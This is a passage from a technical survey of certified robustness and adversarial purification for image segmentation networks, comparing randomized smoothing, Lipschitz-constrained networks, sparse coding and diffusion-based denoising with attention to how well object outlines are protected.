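| Noise-trained network, no vote | none | 91% | 57 | 0% | 0.5 |
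| Vote, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 59 | 11% | 93 |
| Vote, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.75 | 0.34 | 34% | 6 | 40% | 92 |
| Half-size vote, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 54 | 6% | 76 |
| Half-size vote, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.75 | 0.34 | 86% | 54 | 10% | 76 |
| Half-size vote, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 82% | 49 | 16% | 229 |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from training on noise. The vote lowers accuracy by only 3 points at a radius of 0.17, because the pixels it leaves unlabelled are mostly ones the network would have got wrong or ones in classes the benchmark ignores. Shrinking the copies averages away some of the noise, which makes larger radii practical. It also puts outlines on a coarser grid, but this has little effect on pixel accuracy.

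The theorem as printed slightly overstates the guarantee by saying that the thresholded output at a labelled pixel cannot change within the radius. If "road" gets 76% of the votes on the clean image, an attack of size 0.1 can lower that to 62%. "Road" still has the majority, but a model with a threshold of 0.75 now abstains. An attack within the radius therefore cannot replace a certified label with another, but it may be able to make the model abstain, and pixels that only just pass the test are the most vulnerable to this.

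### How small a radius of 0.17 is

A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million values. A perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.17, spread evenly over them, changes each by about 0.02 grey levels. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file, which stores whole grey levels, could change at most about 1,850 values by one level each.

For comparison, an attack that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on the same image has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 56, more than 300 times the certified radius. Even rounding a continuous image to whole grey levels typically moves it by about 2.0, which also exceeds the radius. The certificate therefore does not prove that rounding leaves the vote unchanged, although it almost certainly does, because an error of half a grey level is negligible next to added noise of 64 levels.

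The radius is less negligible when the change is concentrated, since it allows a single colour value to change by 43 grey levels. It is still far too small to erase an object. Erasing a grey pedestrian of 30 by 12 pixels, with a contrast of 0.3 in all three colour channels, takes an $\ell_2$ change of 9.9.

### Unlabelled pixels at the boundary

Fischer and colleagues introduce the method with a certified street scene that has unlabelled areas where several classes meet, which they attribute to ambiguity at those pixels. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*. They marked a band around every boundary in the hand-made labels, with a margin of 10 pixels, and scored SegCertify separately inside and outside it. The radius was 0.17 throughout. ACDC contains street scenes in bad weather, and the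 last two datasets contain varied photographs with many more classes.

| Dataset | Unlabelled near boundaries | Unlabelled elsewhere | Certified correct near boundaries | Certified correct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19.3% | 5.1% | 71% | 92% |
| ACDC | 35.0% | 20.2% | 43% | 64% |
| PASCAL-Context | 26.8% | 20.0% | 37% | 56% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 26.4% | 20.5% | 44% | 54% |

On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstains nearly four times as often near boundaries as elsewhere. Its overall abstention rate was 7.3%, which implies that pixels near boundaries make up about 15% of all pixels and about 41% of those left unlabelled. The difference is smaller on the other datasets, where the network is also unstable inside regions. For ACDC, part of the reason is that the network was trained only on Cityscapes.

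A simple model explains why certification leaves out pixels near outlines. Suppose the added noise shifts the predicted kerb in each copy, with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels. A pixel at distance $d$ from the kerb's average position then gets its usual label in a share $\Phi(d/s)$ of the copies. For that share to exceed a threshold of 0.75, the pixel must be at least $0.67\,s$ away. To get its usual label in 97 of 100 copies, it must typically be about $1.9\,s$ away. If $s$ is 1 pixel, SegCertify therefore leaves a strip about 4 pixels wide unlabelled. Unlimited copies would shrink the strip to about 1.3 pixels, but raising the threshold to certify a larger radius would widen it again.

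The measured rate is consistent with such a strip along every outline. If the band reaches 10 pixels to either side, an unlabelled strip 4 pixels wide fills 20% of it, close to the 19.3% measured on Cityscapes. But the same rate could arise if some outlines were certified right up to the line and others had wide unlabelled areas around them. Telling these cases apart would require sorting the unlabelled pixels by distance from the boundary, which Anani and colleagues did not do.

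SegCertify leaves a larger share of pixels unlabelled in classes with small or thin objects than its overall rate suggests. In a test on 200 Cityscapes images, it left 7% of all pixels unlabelled, but the average of the per-class rates was 21%. At a radius of 0.41, the two figures were 12% and 31%.

The same effect appears in 3D, where Fischer and colleagues also certified a network that labels the parts of an object, such as the wings of an aircraft, from 2,048 points on its surface. The noise moves the points, so a point near the join between two parts can land on the wrong side. At $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, SegCertify abstained on 32% of the points. The rate fell to 16% when the network also received the direction the surface faces at each point. But the noise did not alter those directions, so the certificate does not cover changes to them.

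### Coarser labels for unstable pixels

Many unstable pixels fluctuate between related classes. If the votes at a pixel split between car and truck, neither may reach the threshold, even though almost every vote is for a vehicle. AdaptiveCertify, an algorithm by Anani and colleagues, arranges the classes in a tree and can certify such a pixel as "vehicle". It uses the first set of noisy copies to choose a level of the tree for each pixel, choosing a coarser level when the top class has a smaller lead. It then tests the chosen label on the second set, as SegCertify does. At the same radius, this can only reduce the number of unlabelled pixels.

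A label that covers everything would be easy to certify and useless, so AdaptiveCertify needs a score that penalises vagueness. A correct certified label that covers $G$ of the $K$ classes earns

$$1-\frac{\log G}{\log K}.$$

With the 19 Cityscapes classes, a pixel labeled with a single class, such as "car", scores 1, and a pixel whose label covers two classes, such as "human" for person and rider, scores 0.76. Certified information gain is the average score over all pixels. For SegCertify, which uses only single classes, it equals certified accuracy.

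The coarser labels reduced the share of unlabelled pixels near Cityscapes boundaries from 19.3% to 13.7%, and from 5.1% to 3.7% elsewhere. Information gain near boundaries rose only from 0.71 to 0.72, because the labels on the additional certified pixels were coarse or, in some cases, wrong.

A coarser label helps certify an object's outline only if it doesn't merge the classes on either side of that outline. The label "vehicle" can be certified even when the type of vehicle cannot, and the outline is kept because the road beside it has a different label. At a kerb, the uncertainty is whether a pixel is road or pavement, and a label covering both would remove the kerb from the certified map. In the tree that Anani and colleagues use for street scenes, "road" has no coarser label above it, so AdaptiveCertify does no better than SegCertify on that class.

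Other merged labels do remove boundaries. For example, when votes fluctuate between building and person, the method labels the pixel "obstacle". If a pedestrian stands in front of a wall, the pixels on both sides of the outline may be certified as obstacles, with nothing to separate the person from the wall. This may be acceptable for a car that only needs to know where it can drive, but not for one that has to predict where the pedestrian will walk next.

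### One budget for many pixels

SegCertify examines each pixel as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for it. In reality one perturbed image has to fool all the pixels at once. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, express the difference as

$$\min_{x'}\sum_n \mathbf{1}\big[f_n(x')=y_n\big]\;\ge\;\sum_n\min_{x'}\mathbf{1}\big[f_n(x')=y_n\big].$$

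Here $x'$ ranges over all images within the budget, $f_n(x')$ is the label of pixel $n$, and $y_n$ is its label on the clean image. The left side is the number of pixels that keep their clean-image labels on the worst single image. The right side, which SegCertify estimates, allows a different worst image for each pixel and can be much lower.

Knowing this does not help if every pixel's certificate is a ball around the clean image, because a perturbation just larger than the radius, in any direction, lies outside all the balls. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore use different noise for different parts of the output. They divide the image into a grid, and to label the pixels in one cell, they add light noise to that cell and heavier noise to distant ones. Networks usually label a pixel mainly from its surroundings, so heavy noise far away has little effect on the label.

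Each pixel's certificate then has the form

$$\sum_d w_d\,\delta_d^2<\eta,$$

where $\delta_d$ is the change to input value $d$. The weight $w_d$ is small where the noise is heavy, and $\eta$ grows with the winning label's share. Take an image with two cells, a noise level of 0.25 in the cell being labelled and 0.5 in the other, and a share of 75% for every pixel. For Gaussian noise, each weight is $1/\sigma^2$, which gives 16 and 4, and $\eta$ is $0.674^2$, or 0.455. An attacker who concentrates on one cell can break its certificates with a perturbation of size 0.17. Breaking both cells at once takes 0.21. Between those two budgets, separate certificates guarantee nothing, while the collective one guarantees that half the pixels survive.

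For a real image, this becomes a large optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable per pixel. Grouping pixels and noise levels by cell and relaxing the yes-or-no variables makes the problem manageable and keeps the guarantee valid. The vote still takes a lot of computation. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) report in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that the published version used 153,600 noisy copies and took about 20 minutes for each Cityscapes image.

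A collective certificate gives the number of pixels that keep their labels under attack but does not identify them. In the two-cell example, either half of the kerb might move. The method can be limited to a chosen set of pixels, though, so it could be applied only to those along outlines. It would then guarantee a limit on the share of outline pixels whose labels an attacker could change with any one altered image.

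Lighter noise near the pixel should also make the outline shift less from copy to copy, which would narrow the unlabelled strip. But it weakens the certificate against changes close to that outline.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Massena and colleagues avoid the vote by building a network whose output never changes more than its input does. Total variation denoising has this property automatically, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Computing the exact constant of an ordinary network is intractable, so the researchers constrain every layer to never enlarge the difference between two inputs, and they scale down the sums at shortcuts, where several signals meet. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant $L$ of the whole network, so $L$ is at most 1. The design follows DeepLabV3 rather than a standard transformer, because ordinary attention has no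 finite Lipschitz constant.

Let $M$ be a pixel's margin, the lead of the winning class. The cheapest way to reverse the order is to lower one score by $M/2$ and raise the other by $M/2$, a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of $M/\sqrt2$. The input must therefore change by at least

$$R=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can change the full set of scores by at most $L\epsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. Each pixel has its own scores, so the squares of the perturbation sizes needed to flip them add up. To find the largest number of pixels the attacker could flip, the software sorts them by $R$ and adds up $R^2$, starting with the smallest, until the sum reaches $\epsilon^2$. Pixels that are already wrong add zero to the sum. The pixels that remain after the sum reaches $\epsilon^2$ count towards the certified accuracy.

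This greedy method counts the pixels with the lowest margins as lost first, and margins are lowest along the predicted boundaries. The calculation is pessimistic, since there may be no real image that changes the scores in exactly this way, but it needs only one run of the network.

The next table compares the certified accuracy on 1,024 by 1,024 pixel Cityscapes images with that of SegCertify on an unconstrained network of similar design. Unlabelled pixels count as wrong.

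| Radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Runs per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 53.5% | 60 | 60 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 83.1% | 80 | 62 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 38.9% | 60 | 60 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 84.8% | 120 | 63 |

Every pixel that SegCertify certifies at radius 0.17 is also certified at 0.10, so its 84.8% applies at both radii and its apparently better result at the larger radius cannot be a real advantage. The Lipschitz network is 3 points behind at 0.10 and more than 7 points behind at 0.17.

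The difference in speed is partly due to unoptimised software. Fischer and colleagues took about 30 seconds per image to compute p-values for 100 copies. A count out of 100 has only 101 possible values, so a short precomputed table could replace that step. The network would still have to run 80 or 120 times, which is too slow for a moving car without a great deal of computing power.

The constraint on the layers reduces ordinary accuracy, particularly for smaller classes. When Massena and colleagues trained both versions for accuracy alone, the unconstrained network got 94.4% of pixels right and an mIoU of 64.6, compared with 92.1% and 51.8 for the Lipschitz network. The Lipschitz network's margins were still too small to certify much, so the certified results come from a version trained for larger margins, which made it somewhat less accurate.

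To check how much the result depends on the method of proof, the researchers ran SegCertify on the same Lipschitz network, using small photographs of pets. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz calculation, which runs the network only once. So the Lipschitz bound is fairly tight at small radii for networks built this way, but the gap between the certificate and the damage done by actual attacks widens as the radius grows.

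### Whether 80% certified accuracy protects any boundary

A method can certify 80% of an image's pixels without certifying any object boundary. The band around outlines in Anani and colleagues' test covers about 15% of a Cityscapes image. If that band extends 10 pixels to either side of each outline, one extending 2 pixels would cover only about 3%. SegCertify could certify labels for all the pixels outside this narrower band, about 97% of the image, without certifying the exact position of any kerb or pedestrian.

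If certified pixels lie on both sides of an object's entire outline, with only a few uncertified pixels between them, the boundary is guaranteed to move by no more than those few pixels, which is often what an engineer wants to know. An average over the image does not show whether this condition holds. A distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide could be missing entirely from the certified map without visibly changing the average.

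The accuracy figure for Lipschitz networks is weaker still, because it only limits how many pixels an attacker can flip. Suppose all one million pixels in an image are correct with a margin of 0.01, $L$ is 1 and the budget is 0.1. Flipping a pixel uses up $0.01^2/2$, or 0.00005, of a total of $0.1^2=0.01$, so an attacker could flip at most 200 pixels. The certified accuracy is 99.98%, but no particular pixel is certified, because the attacker could choose any 200. SegCertify's 83% is a stronger guarantee than the 82% next to it in the table, because it consists of known pixels that are all safe at the same time.

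Massena and colleagues also calculated the worst possible IoU for the "person" class on Cityscapes. The attacker can now split the budget between turning people into background and turning background into people.

| Budget | Lowest possible IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 |
| 0.01 | 31.8 |
| 0.025 | 21.2 |
| 0.05 | 11.4 |
| 0.10 | 3.8 |

At a budget of 0.10, the certificate guarantees practically nothing about people, although the certified accuracy over all pixels is about 80%. The bound is certainly loose. A budget of 0.01 amounts to changing one colour value in the image by 2.5 grey levels, and it is hard to believe that such a change could lower IoU by 15 points. But the certificate cannot rule out such a drop, so it gives no assurance about a pedestrian's outline.

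The results for polyps in endoscopy images are similar. At a budget of 0.1, the certificate allows 61% of polyp pixels to be missed on average, and at 0.3 it allows 87%. These figures include pixels that the network misses without any attack, and they vary greatly between images. On one image where a smaller version of the network found 99% of the polyp, the certificate guaranteed that an attack of size 0.25 could hide no more than 14%.

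The same arithmetic could certify a boundary directly. To move a 100-pixel stretch of kerb by 3 pixels, an attacker has to flip 300 particular pixels. If the margin is $g$ in the first row beside the kerb, $2g$ in the second and $3g$ in the third, the squared size of the perturbation must be at least $700\,g^2$ for $L=1$. A budget of 0.1 is too small if $g$ is greater than 0.004. Massena and colleagues designed their framework for many performance measures and any chosen set of pixels, so it could include this calculation. Their published results cover pixel accuracy, missed pixels, stability and IoU, none of which measures the position of an outline.

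### Guarantees against random perturbations

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, certify robustness to larger perturbations by replacing the worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. They choose a set of perturbations and a probability distribution over it, run the network on many samples, and construct a region that should contain the network's scores for nearly all future samples. They call a pixel robust if its original class has the highest score throughout the region, non-robust if another class always does, and unknown if the score ranges overlap.

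The method uses conformal inference, which requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. For each sampled perturbation, the software measures how far the scores stray from their expected range. It ranks these measurements and uses one of the largest to set the size of the region. For example, using the second-largest of 8,000 measurements gives 99.7% confidence that the region covers at least 99.9% of perturbations from the same distribution. This confidence level applies to all pixels together, so the method needs no separate correction for millions of tests.

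A plain box around the scores would be far too large in so many dimensions. An earlier version of the method trained a small second network to imitate the first, calculated exactly what the small network could output, and allowed for the difference between the two. That calculation ran out of time or memory when the perturbation covered many pixels. The new version replaces the small network with what Hashemi and colleagues call a clipping block, which uses the convex hull of a sample of the original network's outputs. It needs no training and can handle perturbations of the whole image.

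Both this method and SegCertify give guarantees that hold "with high probability", but over different sources of randomness. In SegCertify, the randomness comes from sampling noisy copies, and a valid certificate covers every perturbation within the radius. In the conformal method, the perturbations are random, and the guarantee may not hold for a small fraction of them, which are the ones an attacker looks for. In the toy detector with a million pixels, the most damaging perturbation matches the sign of every weight. The chance of drawing it at random is one in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, and no realistic sample would contain anything close to it.

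The guarantee is better suited to corruptions than to adversarial attacks, although Hashemi and colleagues describe their perturbations as adversarial. It could cover sensor noise much stronger than a radius of 0.17 allows, if the sampled noise resembles the camera's. Pixels near an outline are still the most likely to be marked unknown, because a little noise there is enough to make the score ranges of two classes overlap.

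## Denoising and sparse coding as a defence

Adversarial training and certified networks require engineers to retrain or redesign the perception model. Purification is an easier defence that leaves the model unchanged and cleans its input to remove the perturbation before it reaches the model. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the network, the system outputs $f(g(x))$ for an input $x$. Most tests of purification use classifiers, which give one label per image, so they provide little direct evidence about object boundaries.

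### Total variation and quilting before a classifier

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways to clean photographs from ImageNet. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and rounding each colour value to one of eight levels. The other two rebuilt the image:

- Total variation (TV) minimisation kept a random half of the pixels and looked for an image with low TV that agreed with them.
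- Image quilting replaced each 5-by-5-pixel patch with a similar one from a store of a million patches cut from clean photographs.

The attacker knew the network's weights but not that its input was cleaned first. The table shows accuracy in percent for networks that Guo and colleagues retrained on cleaned images, and for a different network with adversarial training. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks search for a small $\ell_2$ perturbation.

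| Attack | TV minimisation | Quilting | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| FGSM, one step | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| FGSM, repeated | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

The adversarially trained network had learned only from one-step FGSM perturbations, which explains why it did well against that attack and badly against the others. Guo and colleagues argued that TV and quilting succeeded because both methods are hard to differentiate and make random choices, so an attacker cannot easily compute which change to the image would do the most harm.

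### Hidden gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that these two properties had mostly hidden the weakness from the attack without removing it. For example, rounding pixel values to eight levels gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, as with Canny edge maps, so projected gradient descent (PGD) stalls. But if a pixel lies close to the border between two levels, moving it one grey level across that border makes the rounded value jump by 36, so the cleaning step enlarges the perturbation.

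To get round a step like this, Athalye and colleagues run the real cleaner when they compute the output, and treat it as if it did nothing when they compute the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

The approximation is useful because a cleaned image resembles its input. They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). When the cleaner is random, they average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). With both techniques, they reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to 0% at the smallest budget in the original tests. For every image, the classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

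They also examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The remaining two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims stood. One of the broken defences, PixelDefend, used a generative model to move a suspicious image towards a more probable one. Its accuracy on small photographs fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

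An adaptive attack is the right test because the deployed system is $f(g(x))$, and its worst case depends on what the cleaning step $g$ does to the perturbation. A perturbation computed against $f$ alone does not account for $g$. The higher figures apply if an attacker does not know about the cleaning step, but only a few cleaning methods are popular, and an attacker can prepare for several of them.

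Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence is hiding its gradient, such as a one-step attack doing more damage than a repeated one, or an attack with no size limit failing to reach 100% success. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a defence can pass this checklist and still hide its gradient.

Simple input-cleaning methods are still vulnerable to attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests them on 60 web-shop pages read by a software agent. The agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise when the attacker did not know the defence, but fell to 8.3% and 12.1% under an adaptive attack.

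### Why the edge theorem for TV does not protect the network

The theorem that TV denoising creates no new edges applies only to the cleaned image $g(x)$, so the network can still lose an outline that is sharp in its input.

TV denoising also leaves some perturbations almost intact. It removes fine grain but reduces the contrast of a disc of radius $r$ by only $2\lambda/r$. If an attacker brightens a disc of radius 30 pixels by 8 grey levels out of 255, a denoiser with $\lambda=0.06$ removes about 1 level, and the other 7 reach the network. An attacker restricted to large, flat patches has less freedom than one who can change each pixel separately, but an adaptive attacker can still search for the most damaging patches.

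Guo and colleagues' version of TV doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it fits only half the pixels. If it leaves out a pixel right beside an edge in a one-dimensional signal, the edge can be on either side of that pixel without changing the TV or the fit. In two dimensions, the neighbouring rows usually narrow down where the edge can be. There is no comparable theorem for quilting, and the outlines in a quilted image are made of fragments of other photographs.

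### Sparse coding with a certificate for the label

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a guarantee that does extend to the classifier's label. Their system describes an image as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, such as the strokes that make up handwritten digits. The description, or code, is

$$\varphi(x)=\arg\min_z\;\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

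The columns of $D$ are the dictionary elements, each with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, and $z$ lists how much of each element the image contains. The second term keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. A linear classifier then computes the label from $z$.

Let $r=x-Dz$ be the part of the image that the code leaves unexplained. At the minimum, every element in use has a correlation of exactly $\lambda$ with $r$, ignoring the sign, and no element has more. An unused element therefore has some slack, $\lambda-|\langle D_i,r\rangle|$, which is how much better it would have to match the remainder before it could enter the code. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is a value that the slack of all but $s$ elements reaches or exceeds. If $\nu$ is the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget and $\tau_s>2\nu$, then

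$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x+v)\|_2\;\le\;\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}\qquad\text{for all }\|v\|_2\le\nu .$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the constant from the restricted isometry property and measures how much the dictionary elements overlap.

This bound limits how far the code moves, but it alone does not guarantee that the same elements stay in use. Unused elements with enough slack stay out, because $r$ is the projection of $x$ onto a convex set and so moves by at most $\nu$. An element in use can still drop out if its coefficient is smaller than the distance the code may move. The selection cannot change if exactly $s$ elements are in use, $\tau_s>2\nu$, and every coefficient in use exceeds $\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$ in size.

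Take a dictionary whose elements do not overlap at all, so $\eta_s=0$ and each coefficient is the image's correlation with the element minus $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.2$ and $\nu=0.07$:

| Element | Correlation | Coefficient | Slack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong outline | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | stays in use |
| Weak outline | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | may vanish |
| Pattern absent from the scene | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | stays out |

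The gap is 0.15, which exceeds $2\nu$, so the bound on the code holds. The weak outline can disappear all the same.

For the label, Sulam and colleagues certify every perturbation up to

$$\nu\;\le\;\min\Big\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\;\frac{\rho\,\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\Big\},$$

where $\rho$ is the winning class's lead over the runner-up and $c_W$ is the largest distance between the weights of two classes. No adaptive attack within this radius can change the label. But a classifier can keep its label after losing a faint stroke, so the certificate does not protect each stroke.

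The conditions are hard to meet for real images. Slack cannot exceed $\lambda$, so the radius cannot exceed $\lambda/2$, and raising $\lambda$ makes the code coarser. Computing $\eta_s$ exactly is generally intractable. A simple upper bound is $(s-1)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest correlation between two elements, and the proof holds only if this bound is below 1. In an artificial dictionary of 120 elements with $\mu=0.054$, that limits codes to at most 19 elements, far fewer than a cluttered street would need.

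Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, but they report certified accuracy on real images only for 200 digits. On those digits, the results were comparable to those of randomized smoothing, and the certificate took almost no computation. They warn that the conditions on overlap may become prohibitive for dictionaries that repeat the same pattern at every position, which are the usual choice for larger images.

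### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic images in many small denoising steps. In 2022, Weili Nie and colleagues used one as a cleaner in a defence called DiffPure. The defence first adds noise to the input,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. It then runs the model backwards from step $t$ to a clean image. The noise is supposed to drown the perturbation, and the model restores what the noise has damaged.

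The difficulty is that the noise also drowns weak boundaries. Take a distant pedestrian of 30 by 12 pixels, whose grey coat differs from the wall behind by 0.1, and a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel. How well a known pattern can stand out from random noise depends on its $\ell_2$ norm divided by the noise's standard deviation. If the ratio is around 1 or lower, even an ideal detector can barely tell whether the pattern is there. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the ratios are:

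| Pattern | $\ell_2$ norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation within the pedestrian's area | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| One long side of the outline moved by 1 pixel | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| One long side moved by 3 pixels | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| The whole pedestrian | 1.90 | 3.2 |

This noise is strong enough to hide the perturbation, and the pedestrian remains detectable. But the noisy image no longer shows exactly where the outline runs, so the model draws a sharp outline where its training images make one likely. Less noise would preserve the outline better, but it would preserve the perturbation equally well, because the ratio between their norms stays the same.

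Purification can still help when a perturbation looks unlike anything in a photograph, because the model removes it as implausible. But an outline displaced by a pixel or two looks natural, so the model cannot detect the error. Learned MRI reconstruction can produce false detail for a similar reason.

In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) added noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to a photograph and denoised it in many steps. The result looked clean, but a flower pot and a person reading had disappeared and the furniture had changed shape. Denoising in a single step kept these objects. A single step estimates the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it tends to blur uncertain detail, whereas many steps produce one sharp image that may be wrong.

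Tests on classifiers show the same trade-off. *ADBM* (2024) reports that adding more noise in DiffPure steadily lowered accuracy on clean images and steadily raised it under attack. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for several kinds of perturbation on ImageNet.

One way to preserve outlines is to supply them separately. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, guide the diffusion model with edge maps at several scales and clean an image in about 0.2 seconds. If the maps come from the attacked image, an attacker can target them too, just as an attacker can target the edge maps used to protect classifiers. The main results are for robust accuracy and image quality, neither of which measures whether outlines stayed in place.

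### Stronger tests of diffusion purifiers

Early tests overstated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, partly because the purifiers are so hard to attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) identifies three obstacles. The gradient can vanish or explode as it passes through a very long chain of denoising steps, computing it takes a lot of memory, and the purifier's random noise changes the result each time. The paper's attack adds a loss at intermediate steps and computes the gradient one segment at a time. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most work on defences had treated BPDA as the strongest attack and that nobody had compared attacks that use the full gradient.

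*ADBM* measured 45.8% accuracy for DiffPure under a stronger adaptive attack, compared with 90.5% on clean images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites other researchers' comprehensive evaluation, which found that earlier work had overestimated the robustness gained from diffusion models. It adds that researchers still disagree about how to treat the randomness in purification. If a purifier gives a different image each time, the same input may be labelled correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, so a tester has to decide what counts as a success.

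*Keep It Real* (2025) started from 64 correctly classified images and estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 steps of PGD. The attack may not have caused all the errors, because the purifier's variability could itself produce wrong labels for images that the classifier usually gets right. The experiment took two days on two large graphics processors. High computing demands also limit other studies. For example, *Divide and Conquer* (2025) tests its purifier on a random subset of 512 images.

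Purifiers are weakest against perturbations that resemble natural images. *TARO* (2026) uses DiffBreak, an adaptive attack that makes broad, smooth changes but leaves the image looking similar to the original to human viewers. On CIFAR-10, it cut the accuracy of both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. DiffBreak isn't restricted by the usual $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ limit, so this result is not directly comparable with the 45.8%. The purifier that *TARO* proposes did much better, though it needs independent testing. *NADD* (2026) describes another defence that amplifies the noise, which by the calculation above should put weak outlines at greater risk.

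None of these evaluations measures masks or outlines. A classifier may still recognise a dog whose ears the purifier has redrawn, so whole-image accuracy probably overstates how well purification preserves boundaries.

### Denoised smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs a network that works well on noisy copies of an image. Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020 to put a denoiser in front of the network, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Each copy passes through the denoiser and then the network, and the vote proceeds as usual.

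The certificate holds regardless of the denoiser's quality, because the proof treats the denoiser as part of the black box. A poor denoiser makes the votes disagree, so the method leaves more pixels unlabelled. But if the denoiser makes the same mistake in almost every copy, such as replacing the flower pot with wall, the method certifies that mistake, and the pot's pixels get a valid certificate for "wall".

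Laousy and colleagues applied the idea to segmentation, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and a transformer trained only on clean images. The table compares their results on Cityscapes with those of SegCertify, Fischer and colleagues' method, which needs a network trained on noise. Both groups used the same 100 images.

| Method | Radius | Correct pixels | mIoU | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
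| SegCertify, full size | 0.17 | 88% | 59 | 11% |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.17 | 77% | 41 | 24% |
| SegCertify, full size | 0.34 | 34% | 6 | 40% |
| SegCertify, half size | 0.34 | 86% | 54 | 10% |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.34 | 65% | 28 | 36% |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.67 | 47% | 15 | 53% |
| SegCertify, half size, stricter vote | 0.82 | 82% | 49 | 16% |

Laousy and colleagues report an average gain of 21 points in accuracy over earlier methods on two datasets. On Cityscapes, their method beats SegCertify at larger radii only when SegCertify runs at full size. Fischer and colleagues had already published half-size results that are much better than those with the denoiser. The case for denoising is stronger on PASCAL-Context, where it raised certified accuracy from 55% to 67% at a radius of 0.17. Even there, part of the gain may come from the transformer, which got 85% of pixels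 right without noise, compared with 53% for SegCertify's network.

The denoiser accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels. A Cityscapes image is 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high, so it has to shrink by a factor of eight in width and four in height. A distant pedestrian 30 pixels tall and 12 wide is then about 7 pixels tall and 1.5 wide, and enlarging the image afterwards cannot restore the outline. Laousy and colleagues call this resizing the main limitation of their method.

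Denoising in many steps instead of one lowered accuracy at the 0.17 radius from 77% to 70% and mIoU from 41 to 27. It also required 258 denoiser calls per copy with the heaviest noise.

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, used the same method on chest X-rays, skin lesions and images of the colon. They report a certified Dice score, which is twice the shared area of two masks divided by the sum of their areas. These are the scores for one network, ResUNet++, on a set of chest X-rays:

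| Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

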